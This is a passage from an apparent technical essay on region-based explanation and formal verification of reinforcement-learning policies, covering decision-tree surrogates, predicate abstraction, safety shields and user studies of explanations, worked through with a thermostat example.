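Ringer and Tokic then tried to shorten their trees. Some of this costs nothing: if both branches below a test lead to the same action, the test can go. The best of their methods goes further. It counts how often the agent passes through each node, removes a batch of the least visited nodes, and runs the pruned tree to see whether its return is still acceptable. If it isn't, the method halves the batch and tries again. The minimum return in round i is

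R_min,i = min(max(Rᵢ₋₁ − Δ, Φ), Γ).

Each round may therefore lower the return by up to Δ, but never below the floor Φ. The cap Γ, the original tree's return minus Δ, keeps the requirement from rising if a round does unusually well.

The test runs are necessary because Ringer and Tokic point out that some rarely visited nodes are crucial for the return. In a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, the return fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 155 with 120 leaves, then recovered to 206 with 32 leaves. Either the pruning eventually removed harmful branches or part of the recovery was luck, since returns varied widely between episodes.

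This procedure suits building a compact controller but is risky for explaining the network, because it checks only the pruned tree's return, not whether the tree still chooses the network's actions. The faulty thermostat's region above 35 °C is the kind of region it would remove. Hardly any run reaches such temperatures, and without the region the tree would cool a hot room, so its return might even improve.

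### A tree with 99 percent fidelity

A surrogate can do well on one measure and badly on another, so it helps to keep three of them apart:

- return, the reward the surrogate collects when it controls the agent;
- fidelity on visited observations, the share of observations from test runs at which surrogate and policy choose the same action;
- agreement over the observation space, the share of the whole space, by volume, on which they choose the same action.

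Suppose an engineer fits a tree with three leaves to the faulty thermostat, using readings from a normal year.

| Temperature | Share of readings | Thermostat | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 19 °C | 40% | heat | heat |
| 19 to 23 °C | 45% | do nothing | do nothing |
| 23 to 35 °C | 14% | cool | cool |
| Above 35 °C | 1% | heat | cool |

CART places its two thresholds at 19 and 23 °C because these splits separate the actions best. The tree's fidelity is 99 percent, but it agrees with the thermostat over only 78 percent of the sensor range from 0 to 45 °C, because it is always wrong above 35 °C. If the reward measures comfort, the tree's return is higher than the thermostat's. An engineer who uses the tree to find out what the thermostat does at 40 °C therefore gets the wrong answer, despite the tree's high fidelity and return.

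The same fidelity could also result from a harmless error. If the tree switched at 18.9 °C instead of 19 °C, had no other error, and 1 percent of readings fell between those temperatures, its fidelity would again be 99 percent, but it would agree with the agent over 99.8 percent of the sensor range.

Fidelity also depends on which policy controls the room during the test. The thermostat heats a hot room and keeps it hot, so its runs contain many of the readings at which it and the tree disagree. The tree cools the room, and the temperature soon leaves that range, so fidelity measured on the tree's runs would be higher even though neither policy has changed.

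None of these studies reports agreement over the whole space among its main results. One could estimate it by querying the surrogate and the policy at random points within the sensor limits. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues rejected random sampling for their training data because it scales poorly with the number of inputs. Many random points would also be impossible combinations of sensor readings, so low agreement may not matter in practice. A list of where the surrogate and the policy disagree is more useful than either percentage.

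### 1,801 leaves for one drone

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained simulated drones to find three targets on a 20-by-20 grid while exchanging messages, then fitted a decision tree to each drone's policy. The trees' fidelity was 78.2 percent with the 14 raw inputs and 97.9 percent with hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in radio range.

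These features also change the shape of the regions. "Nearest target within 3.5 cells" is a disc around each target, which a tree on raw coordinates could only approximate with many boxes. Even with these features, each tree has about 1,801 leaves. Limiting each path from root to leaf to ten tests makes the tree smaller but reduces fidelity to 91.2 percent. For human auditors, Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting parts with 8 to 15 nodes that lead to collision-prone leaves.

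A fidelity of 97.9 percent means that tree and network disagree on 2.1 percent of decisions. If disagreements were independent, a drone's tree would deviate from its network at least once in 98.6 percent of 200-step episodes. Farooq and Iqbal use a program to calculate the probability of a collision when trees control the drones, and then derive a limit for the networks:

p_network ≤ p_tree + H · ε = 0.003 + 200 · 0.021 ≈ 4.2,

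where H is the number of steps and ε the share of disagreements. A probability can never exceed 1, so this limit is useless, as they say themselves. It assumes that every disagreement could cause a collision. To guarantee a collision probability below 1 percent in this way, tree and network could disagree only once in about 28,600 decisions.

The actual disagreements are much less dangerous. Of these, 68 percent occur where at least three other drones are in radio range, and only 7 percent occur within two cells of another drone. In 10,000 simulated episodes, the networks collided in 0.2 percent, close to the 0.3 percent calculated for the trees. They found all three targets in 48.2 percent of episodes, compared with 43.8 percent calculated for the trees. The evidence that the trees' safety carries over to the networks is therefore statistical, since it comes from simulated trajectories,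 and it applies to the starting positions used in the simulation.

### When the tree replaces the network

Logemann and Veith object that a tree learned from trajectories covers only past behaviour, which is correct as long as the network controls the agent. Bastani and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the tree control the agent instead. The tree is then the policy, so its leaves list the policy's regions exactly and completely. How closely the tree matches the network no longer affects whether a statement about the agent is true.

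Verification also becomes easier. For each of five states, a program needed less than three seconds to calculate how far the inputs to the Pong tree can change before its action could change. For a neural network trained on the same game, a verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states and had not produced a result for the fifth after an hour.

In one experiment, a network and a VIPER tree with 31 nodes played a simplified Pong game, in which the paddle has to keep a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. Both played perfectly in the test runs. A solver then searched for a starting position from which the tree loses and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not lose from that position, so the fault came from the imitation. A reader who took the tree as an explanation of the network would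 have wrongly blamed the network.

However, the tree was easy to repair as a controller. Bastani and colleagues found the region where it chose the bad action and added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses from any of the permitted starting positions.

The objection about past behaviour still partly applies. In places without samples, a leaf's action depends on where the nearest threshold happened to fall. The leaf correctly describes what the agent will do there, but there is no reason to expect the action to be good until someone tests or proves it. A perfect return does not replace such a proof. In CartPole, a VIPER tree and its network both kept the pole up in every test, but neither was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the upright position.

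Replacing the network with a tree can also reduce performance substantially. Using Ringer and Tokic's HalfCheetah tree would reduce the return by 44 percent. If an engineer keeps the network to avoid such a loss, the tree again only approximates the network, and Logemann and Veith's objection applies in full. Chang and colleagues can verify a tree and leave the network in control because their tree is an exact conversion of the network.

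## What do regions say about behaviour over time?

An exact map of a policy shows which action the agent takes for each observation, but not which observation comes next, because that depends on the environment.

### One thermostat in two places

The sound thermostat has a sensor that reports whole degrees once an hour. The thermostat heats at 18 °C or below, does nothing from 19 to 23 °C, and cools at 24 °C or above. The temperature drops by 1 °C in an hour without heating or cooling and by 2 °C in an hour of cooling. An hour of heating raises it by 6 °C in an office and by 22 °C in a small equipment cupboard with the same heater. Both start at 17 to 20 °C, and the equipment in them fails at 40 °C.

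In the office, a run that starts at 18 °C goes to 24, 22, 21, 20, 19 and back to 18 °C, then repeats. In the cupboard, one hour of heating raises the temperature from 18 to 40 °C. The action map is the same in both places, and heating at 18 °C looks correct in both.

The difference lies in the closed loop, the agent and its environment together, where each action influences the next observation. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows action a in state s, and S₀ the set of starting states. The states that the agent can reach within t steps are then

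R₀ = S₀ and Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ ∪ {f(s, π(s)) : s ∈ Rₜ}.

If the environment is random, f has to return every outcome that has a probability above zero. In the office, the reachable set begins as the starting temperatures. The first hour adds 23 and 24 °C to the set, the second adds 22 °C, the third adds 21 °C, and the fourth adds nothing. The full set therefore runs from 17 to 24 °C, however long the thermostat operates.

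A safety proof can use any set of states that contains every starting state and no failure, as long as no step leads out of the set. It doesn't have to be the exact reachable set. In the office, the set of all temperatures below 40 °C qualifies. In the cupboard, no such set exists, because 18 °C is a starting temperature and leads straight to 40 °C, which is a failure.

The office run also jumps from the heating region to the cooling region, although the two don't touch. A neighbourhood graph like Logemann and Veith's, which joins regions that share a boundary, would not show this step. To show behaviour over time, a region map has to link regions by the agent's movements between them. One can estimate these links from recorded runs or prove them from a model of the environment.

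### TripleTree: regions with similar consequences

Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, estimate the links from data. Their tree grows much like a CART tree, but each leaf stores three predictions: the agent's action, the value (the discounted sum of the rewards that followed), and the change in the state by the next step. For each of the three, the quality of a split is the reduction in impurity,

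Q = I − (n₀I₀ + n₁I₁)/n,

where I is the impurity of the n samples before the split, and I₀ and I₁ are the impurities of the two parts. Impurity is the variance for continuous quantities and the Gini measure for discrete actions. The tree chooses the split with the highest value of

Q* = θ_A · Q_A/I_A,root + θ_V · Q_V/I_V,root + θ_D · Q_D/I_D,root,

where A, V and D stand for action, value and change (derivative). Dividing by the impurity of the whole data set puts the three on a common scale, and the user sets the weights θ. With all the weight on the action, the result is an ordinary surrogate of the policy. With weight on the other two, the tree may split a region where the agent always heats, because heating at 5 °C and at 18 °C has different consequences.

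To link the leaves, the method divides each run into visits, unbroken stretches within one leaf. The estimated probability of moving from leaf L to leaf L′ is

P(L → L′) = (visits to L that end with a move to L′) / (all visits to L).

Each link also stores the average length of those visits. In the office run from 18 °C, every visit to the heating region leads to the cooling region, so the estimate for that link is 1. But a run that starts at 17 °C goes to 23 °C, straight from the heating region to the region where the thermostat does nothing. An estimate of 1 therefore means only that the recorded runs contain no exception.

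Bewley and Lawry first tried the method on a vehicle that accelerates left or right on a straight road with a wall at each end. Under one reward scheme, the action map has an isolated patch near the right wall where the vehicle accelerates to the right. A crash is already unavoidable there, so the agent accelerates to collect reward for its speed before it hits the wall. The stored values and changes help a reader understand such a patch.

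They also grew a tree with 450 leaves from 100,000 observations of a LunarLander agent. To find typical paths, they searched for the most probable chain of leaves between two areas and fitted a path to the predicted changes. This showed behaviour that isn't visible in a list of actions. The agent takes a wider approach from the right than from the left and sometimes misses the landing zone, then shuffles along the ground into position, which reduces its reward. When the craft tilts one way, it returns directly to upright, but when it tilts the other way, it tends to overshoot.

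These paths are reconstructions, however. If one run moves from leaf A to leaf B and another from B to C, the search can join the two moves even if no run could make both. A search that finds no path shows only that the recorded moves contain none, although Bewley and Lawry suggest that it gives information about which states the agent cannot reach.

### Abstract policy graphs

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build a graph whose nodes are groups of states that the agent treats alike. Their algorithm first groups recorded states by action. It then splits a group wherever a yes-or-no feature strongly affects the value of its states. The importance of a feature is the size of

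I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀p₁),

where q₀ and q₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and p₀ and p₁ are their shares of the group. If the averages are −3 and −7 and the shares are equal, the importance is 4 · 0.5 = 2. In the experiments the algorithm kept splitting while any importance exceeded 1, so it would split this group.

The weight of a link is the share of recorded transitions that lead from one group to the other. For forecasts over several steps, Topin and Veloso assume that the next group depends only on the present one, which can make the forecasts wrong. In the office's repeating cycle, the thermostat does nothing at 22, 21, 20 and 19 °C, and only the last of these leads to heating, so the link from "do nothing" to "heat" has a weight of 1/4. At 22 °C, the graph gives a 25 percent chance of heating after one hour and a (3/4)⁴ = 32 percent chance that the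 thermostat stays in the region for four more hours. In fact, it will start heating after exactly four hours. Further splits would reduce the error but enlarge the graph. TripleTree's average visit length, four hours here, preserves some of this timing information.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on a simulated production task in which an agent makes items from other items. In a version with 32,768 states, the graph predicted future actions consistently well when production was deterministic. When there was a chance that ingredients would not be used up, accuracy fell steadily as the graph predicted more steps ahead. As the task grew from 32 to about 1.07 billion states, the number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items.

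Building these small graphs took a lot of data. Each used half as many transitions as its task has non-terminal states, or about 268 million for the largest task. The policies came from value iteration, an exact planning method, so the results don't show how compact the graph would be for a trained neural network.

### Links that a solver proves

Policy predicate abstraction, which Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, introduced, replaces recorded transitions with proofs. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the state, such as T ≥ 40, and each possible combination of answers defines a region. Region A has a link to region B if

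there is an s in A with f(s, π(s)) in B.

A solver uses the network's weights and a model of the environment to determine this for each pair of regions. The links look like those of the other two methods but mean something different.

| | Link from A to B | No link from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| TripleTree, abstract policy graphs | a recorded run made this move | no recorded run made it |
| Policy predicate abstraction | at least one state in A leads to B | no state in A leads to B |

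If the model is right and no chain of links leads from a starting region to a failure, the agent never fails. A chain that leads to a failure may be a false alarm, because the agent may enter a region in a state that doesn't permit the next link.

The method also keeps each solver call small, because a single link requires only one copy of the network instead of the one per step used in the tests by Chang and colleagues.

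### How the refinement loop removes false alarms

The original method needed a person to choose the predicates. With too few, the regions are large and each solver call is expensive. With too many, the number of regions explodes. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice with a loop:

1. The algorithm starts without predicates, so a single region contains every state.
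2. It computes the links from the starting regions onwards and looks for a chain to a failure. If it finds none, the policy is safe.
3. If it finds a chain, it checks whether the environment would allow the same actions to cause a failure from a real starting state, whatever the agent would choose. If not, it adds predicates that trace the unmet condition back along the chain, and returns to step 2.
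4. If the environment allows it, the algorithm takes one such run and checks whether the policy would choose each action. If so, the failure is real. Otherwise, it adds predicates that separate the state where the policy chose differently from the state that justified the link, and returns to step 2.

In the office, the algorithm needs three rounds to check the faulty thermostat, which also heats above 35 °C. In the first round, the only region contains both starting temperatures and failures. No run starts at 40 °C or more, so the algorithm adds the predicate T ≥ 40. In the second round, it finds a link to failure, because the thermostat would heat at 36 °C and reach 42 °C. But an hour of heating from a temperature between 17 and 20 °C doesn't lead to 40 °C. The algorithm therefore traces T ≥ 40 back one step, which gives T + 6 ≥ 40, or T ≥ 34, and adds this as the next predicate. In the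 third round, no temperature below 34 °C leads to 34 °C or above. This completes the proof that the fault never takes effect in this office.

The fourth step matters in a different situation. Suppose a sealed case starts at 20 °C, keeps its temperature when the thermostat does nothing, and must stay below 24 °C. The algorithm finds a link to failure because heating at 18 °C leads to 24 °C. The environment also allows a failure from 20 °C, since heating there would lead to 26 °C, but the thermostat does nothing at 20 °C. A predicate that separates 18 °C from 20 °C removes the false alarm.

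Vinzent and colleagues check only one concrete run per round, so their algorithm may refine a chain that another run would have confirmed. They prove that the algorithm still eventually reaches the right answer. In their experiments, the general verification tool nuXmv sometimes found failures more effectively, but only their method proved any policy safe.

*Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues) gives running times for a sliding-tile puzzle and for Blocksworld, where an agent stacks blocks and must not leave too many on the table. Moves can fail by chance, and the proof covers both success and failure. The table shows the 2023 method's average times on the Blocksworld policies that ignore the cost of moves. Runs that exceeded the 12-hour limit count as 24 hours.

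| | Two layers of 16 ReLUs | Two layers of 32 | Two layers of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 5 s | 19 s | 160 s |
| 6 blocks | 92 s | 150 s | 3.6 h |
| 8 blocks | 3.6 h | 22 h (most runs over the limit) | all runs over the limit |

In the 18 test problems, at least one variant of the method proved the policy safe in 15 cases and unsafe in one, and no variant decided the other two. Some variants identified the inputs that matter to the network's decision in order to choose better predicates, but no variant was clearly best, and choosing predicates at random often took a similar amount of time.

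A yes-or-no answer can't show that failures are possible but rare. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to give upper and lower bounds on the probability of failure. These bounds follow from the model, whereas the percentages in TripleTree come from counting recorded visits.

### Shields and the regions they create

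A shield is a program that blocks an agent's action if it could lead to danger. To decide which actions to block, one first computes the risk of a state, risk(s, h), which is the lowest probability of a failure within h steps that any policy could achieve from there. The risk of an action is then

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. It is the probability of a failure if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The user sets a threshold ε for acceptable risk, which divides the states into four categories:

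- safe, if the risk of every action is at most ε;
- critical, if this holds for some actions but not for others;
- dangerous, if every action exceeds ε but nothing has failed yet;
- unsafe, if a failure has already occurred.

In a critical state, the shield allows only the actions within the threshold. In a dangerous state, it allows only the least risky action.

For the cupboard with ε = 0, heating is acceptable up to 17 °C, since it leads to 39 °C at most. Temperatures from 18 to 39 °C are critical, because heating would cause a failure but cooling would not. If the sound thermostat selects heating at 18 °C, the shield blocks it, preventing a failure. In the office, the critical region starts only at 34 °C. Unlike action regions, these regions depend on the environment.

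A shield is usually a lookup table too large to read. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) explains it with three levels of trees. The first sorts states into the four categories. The second shows which actions the shield allows in the states at one leaf of the first. The third lists the most probable ways a blocked action leads to failure, adding them until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake where each move has a 5 percent chance of slipping in another direction, and the threshold is 7.5 percent. The third tree shows that moving north from one position leads into a hole with a probability of at least 8 percent, even if the agent takes the safest actions afterwards.

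Rieder and colleagues report these sizes for a simulated motorway and for a taxiing aircraft that has to follow the centreline. The last column is an average over several trees.

| Task | Entries in lookup table | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes, level 1 | Nodes, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
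| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

They describe their trees as several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield, but most of that reduction comes from replacing the table with a single tree. With three lanes and variable speed, the single tree is already 418 times smaller than the table. The two levels together have about 102 nodes, and the single tree has 5.4 times as many. In three of the six tasks, the two levels have slightly more nodes than the single tree, but a user who only wants to know whether a situation is critical can stop after the first level.

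These trees are exact for every state of the model, so they avoid the fidelity problems of surrogates. They are small partly because they use hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. They explain the shield rather than the agent, so if the shield allows both braking and changing lanes, the trees don't show which the network will choose.

### Where guarantees over many steps stop

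*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise guarantees, which concern one decision, from multi-step guarantees, which concern whole runs. Step-wise tools, such as those that prove a claim about a single region, are the most mature. They need no model of the environment, but a policy can pass a robustness check at every step and still fail because small errors accumulate. Only three tools in the survey's overview are multi-step.

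Multi-step proofs need either known dynamics or a model that conservatively encloses them. One approach computes an enclosure of all the states the agent could be in after each step. The enclosures are usually too large, and the excess can build up. If each step added half a degree of excess at the upper end and nothing removed it, the computed upper limit for the office would drift from 24 to 40 °C in 32 steps, and the analysis would raise a false alarm.

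Other approaches have different limits. To check a rule about the order of events, a verifier combines the model with an automaton that tracks the rule, and the combination can be exponentially larger than the original system. Barrier functions, from control theory, mark out a set of states that the system never leaves. They can cover unlimited time, but if the function is itself a neural network, someone has to verify that network too. Checking a sample of runs scales better but gives statistical confidence instead of certainty. Marzari and colleagues note that shields have mainly been demonstrated on small, discrete tasks. They also found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, which makes it hard to say how large a policy these methods can handle.

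Agents with memory are harder to verify, because a proof has to cover every memory state that a real history could produce. Existing methods tend to also include states that no real history could produce, which leads to more false alarms.

An engineer rarely knows the dynamics exactly, but a proof can cover a range of them. For the faulty thermostat, one such proof uses the set of all temperatures up to 35 °C. If an hour of heating adds at most 17 °C, no step leads out of this set, because within it the thermostat heats only at 18 °C or below. The proof therefore holds for the office and any other room within that limit, and nobody has to measure the exact rise. If heating adds 18 °C, the temperature can rise from 18 to 36 °C, where the thermostat heats again and takes it to 54 °C.

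## Do region-level explanations help people predict an agent?

A reader can have an exact region map and still be unable to predict what the agent will do next. Only tests with people can show whether a map helps, and such tests are rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) reports that a survey by Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly points out that the work it discusses had no human experiments to support the claim that decision trees are easier to understand than a black box.

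### Predicting, finding faults and feeling sure

Researchers can ask participants to predict the agent's action in a given situation and count the correct answers. They can also ask participants to find a fault, such as the condition that triggers bad behaviour, or to say how well they feel they understand the agent, usually on a rating scale. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), a randomised trial with 70 people, has one hypothesis about how accurately participants recognise the causes of an agent's failures and separate ones about their satisfaction, trust and mental effort.

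A user's feeling of understanding is no substitute for correctly predicting an agent or finding its faults. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that ratings show only users' opinions, not whether an explanation works for a given problem. *A Comparative User Evaluation* compares its method with two earlier ones that also used agents trained on different rewards, and its results support this argument. With all three methods, participants performed poorly but felt confident, and their ratings had little or no correlation with their accuracy.

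*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) reports a large study in which 75.5 percent of participants preferred written summaries of an agent to demonstrations of its behaviour. That preference alone doesn't show that they could predict the agent better after reading a summary, either.

### CAPS: regions with names

McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, tested prediction directly. Their method takes fewer than 500 recorded steps of an agent and uses a tree to sort them into groups of similar states. The groups become the nodes of a graph, and arrows show the agent's likely actions and where they lead. A taller tree gives more groups, so CAPS chooses the height that minimises

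value error + average action entropy + α · (number of groups).

The value error measures how badly the graph predicts future reward. The entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action within a group, and α sets the penalty for a large graph. Finally, CAPS labels each group with phrases the user has written, such as "on the left slope" or "moving right slowly". It uses a phrase if the phrase applies to a large enough share of the group, so a label is mostly true of its group but doesn't mark the group's exact borders.

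The study recruited 120 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and did not require them to know any machine learning. Each saw a frame from MountainCar, with one of three graphs or none. They had to say which group the frame belonged to. They were then told the correct group and had to say which action the agent would probably take. The two rival graphs were Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graph, whose nodes had no descriptions, and a graph by Zahavy and colleagues that illustrated its nodes with pictures.

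| Explanation | Answers | Correct group | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | n/a | 3% | n/a |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract gives a larger difference, 80 percent versus 10 percent, but those figures cover only the 20 slowest answers in each condition.

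Workers without a graph were right only 3 percent of the time, although the car has three actions and blind guessing should be right about a third of the time. Presumably most of them chose the obvious action, driving towards the goal, when the agent was doing something else. McCalmon and colleagues picked the task because its solution is counter-intuitive. An explanation would probably add less where people can already predict the agent well by common sense.

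The study is good evidence that a small, labelled graph can help laypeople predict an agent. It is weaker evidence about regions themselves, because the graphs differed in both how they grouped states and how they described the groups. All three test frames came from one episode, so the study did not test whether a map helps with situations missing from the recordings, which is the main advantage of regions over a log.

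### Strategic states: grouping by where the agent is heading

Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, question whether people should see action regions at all. Their first example is a grid world with four rooms, where the agent has to reach a goal in one corner. Grouping the agent's positions by action produces patches that are scattered over every room and hard to describe in words.

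Their method groups states by the policy's dynamics instead. It gives a move from state s to state s′ the length −log f(s, s′), where f(s, s′) is the probability that the agent makes that move in one step. Probabilities multiply along a route while their logarithms add, so the shortest route is also the most probable one. The method puts states connected by probable routes in the same cluster. In each cluster, it picks a few strategic states that lie on many of the routes out of the cluster and are not too close to one another. In the grid world, the clusters match the rooms almost perfectly and the strategic states are the doors.

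For their user study, Luss and colleagues trained two agents on a small version of Pac-Man, one to eat the food and one to hunt the ghost. They received 37 responses from people with technical backgrounds and removed five as probable duplicates. Each participant saw ten explanations made of strategic states and ten made of rules from a VIPER tree, and answered "Eat", "Hunt" or "Unclear" for each. To be fair to VIPER, they showed its five rules with three boards that marked where Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill could be.

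Participants identified the agent significantly more often with strategic states than with the tree (p = 0.01). They answered "Unclear" for fewer than 5 percent of the strategic-state explanations and more than 25 percent of the tree explanations, so their accuracy with the tree was below 75 percent.

This task suits strategic states because participants had to name the agent's goal, and a strategic state is an intermediate goal. Participants did not have to predict the agent's next move, which the tree's rules specify. Someone who knows that the agent hunts the ghost may still not know whether it will turn left or right next. Luss and colleagues conjecture that their result arose because intermediate goals are easier to follow.

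### Predicting a controller from a tree

*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) tested a decision tree, a program and two kinds of text on 231 participants. Overall, people predicted the agent's decisions more accurately with the tree but preferred to work with text. Participants with little computing experience, however, predicted significantly better with one of the texts than with the tree or the program. A study that recruits only engineers could therefore overstate how much trees help other people.

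Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, fitted a decision tree to an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission and extracted the path of tests behind each decision. A language model then turned the path into a short explanation. The 29 participants, all university students, predicted the agent's next action first without an explanation and then with one. For comparison, they also saw explanations written by a human expert, explanations that the language model wrote from samples of the agent's states and actions, and the tests on the path stated in plain template sentences.

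The study reports odds, the ratio of correct to wrong predictions. With the language model's text based on the path, they were

- 4 times the odds without an explanation;
- 14 times the odds with text based on samples;
- 18 times the odds with the template sentences.

For example, if half of the predictions with sample-based text were correct, a ratio of 14 would mean that about 93 percent were correct with path-based text. Results with path-based text did not differ significantly from those with the human expert's explanations.

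If the three ratios are comparable, the template sentences were worse than no explanation, since the odds were about 4.5 times as high without one. These sentences literally describe one region of the tree. The same information helped once the language model had turned it into a statement about what the agent was trying to do. This is one small study, however. The strategies in its mission, such as exploring every room before clearing rubble, are easy to put into words, but a voltage controller may have no such strategy to describe.

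The students' preferences again did not match their accuracy. They had no clear preference between path-based and sample-based text, although they predicted much better with one than with the other. In interviews, some admitted that a sample-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the path-based one. The students also could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations.

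Zhang and colleagues also gave the prediction task to a language model. It had particular trouble when a rescuing agent was about to complete a short-term goal. It correctly predicted 8 of 20 following actions from path-based text and 15 of 20 from sample-based text. The path gives the conditions for the current action but little about what comes after it, just as an action map doesn't show the links between regions.

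Some studies with trees measure how well people make decisions with an agent's advice. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), a robot advised people whether they needed protective gear at each of 45 locations, and explained its advice with the path through a tree of its policy. Participants made more correct decisions when the robot also described what had changed in the tree since its last update than when it gave only the path or no explanation. People can follow good advice without being able to predict it, so this result doesn't show that the explanations helped participants predict the robot.

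### Finding a fault with recorded clips

Among studies of explanations that show trajectories, the best comparison is Amitai and colleagues' debugging study of the query tool ASQ-IT. Thirteen graduate students had to find what triggers a driving agent's hidden fault. The trigger was being in lane 2 and above another car. Eight students could query recordings of the agent, and five watched a fixed series of clips that HIGHLIGHTS had selected. The researchers gave 3 points for the exact trigger and 1 for a partly correct answer.

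The students with queries averaged 1.88 points at the end, against 1.4 for the HIGHLIGHTS group, and four of the eight found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. After two sample clips, before they could investigate this agent, the query group had averaged 1.0 and the HIGHLIGHTS group 2.0. The query group then improved, while three of the five HIGHLIGHTS students dropped the correct hypothesis for a vaguer one. They complained that they could not call up the clips they needed to test an idea.

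With 13 people, these differences could easily be chance, and one author sat in on every session. Satisfaction was also higher in the query group, so in this study it matched performance.

A query such as "starts in lane 2, above another car" describes a region, so the students used regions to decide where to look and trajectories to see what happened there. The study therefore suggests that interactive search is better than a fixed selection of clips, but not that trajectories are better than regions.

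### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have given one group a region map and another group recorded runs of the same agent, then tested both on the same task. One may exist, since work of this kind appears under many headings. Luss and colleagues deliberately left out methods that display trajectories. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but their participants read a language model's prose in both cases. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) made a similar comparison between chart-based and animated summaries of several agents, but it did not test a map from observations to actions.

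A fair experiment would randomly assign people to receive a region map, a good trajectory tool, both, or neither, with equal time and the same variable names for everyone. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a simple task that could be the core of this experiment, in which participants receive a CartPole policy and five sample states and work out the action in each. Their answers should be checked against the original policy rather than a surrogate, because a map with the same errors as the surrogate could otherwise score well.

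The choice of test states could decide the result. A map has an advantage for questions about 40 °C if no recorded run got that hot, while clips should help more with questions about the next ten steps. The experiment would need both kinds of question, scored separately, and a hidden fault for participants to find. It would also need far more than 13 people, because distinguishing 70 from 80 percent correct takes about 290 independent answers per group at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

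*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people use different mental models in different contexts to reconstruct a policy from sample states, and that choosing samples to match the mental model can improve their performance. Badly matched clips would therefore make trajectories look less helpful as explanations than they are.

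### What makes a region map hard to use

**Number of regions.** McCalmon and colleagues tested graphs of different sizes and found that the size chosen by their formula best balanced comprehension and certainty about the action. At every size, at least 90 percent of the people who found the right group also named the right action, so the difficulty lies in finding the group. People would very probably do badly with the 1,801 leaves of a drone's decision tree, though this is a conjecture. But fewer regions are not always better. Saulières points out that minimising the number of abstract states can merge states that a user regards as different. In the Pac-Man study, participants found VIPER's display unclear more than a quarter of the time, even though it had only five rules.

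None of these studies isolates the effect of tree depth. Errors probably accumulate as the tree gets deeper. If any mistake leads to the wrong leaf, a reader who gets each test right 95 percent of the time will get through ten tests correctly only about 60 percent of the time.

**Conditions that mix variables.** The effect of these conditions on people is also conjecture. Language models rated the understandability of ORCAID's slanted rules, and nobody has measured whether readers predict better from an inner box than from the inequalities it replaces. A good test would use the thermostat that heats when T + 0.1U is below 20, giving one group two slanted regions and the other a staircase of 20 boxes. The group with the slanted regions could well predict better, because their rule needs arithmetic but only one comparison.

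**Variables without everyday meaning.** This problem has the best evidence. In the CAPS study, people found the right group most often with verbal labels, less often with pictures and almost never without either, although the groups also differed between these conditions. Amitai and colleagues replaced the agent's raw state, a matrix of positions and speeds, with phrases like "behind a car" because users in pilot studies could not formulate queries in terms of the raw state. In a separate test, 40 laypeople still had trouble with these phrases. About 90 percent of their wrong answers came from confusing relative positions, such as whether the agent was behind or in front of the other car, or from misunderstanding constraints on what happens during a clip.

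Someone also has to write the phrases. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, agree that unexplained groups of states are hard to understand, but argue that writing descriptions by hand takes too much work in complex environments. They instead score how much each input matters in a group, though the reader still has to understand what the inputs mean.
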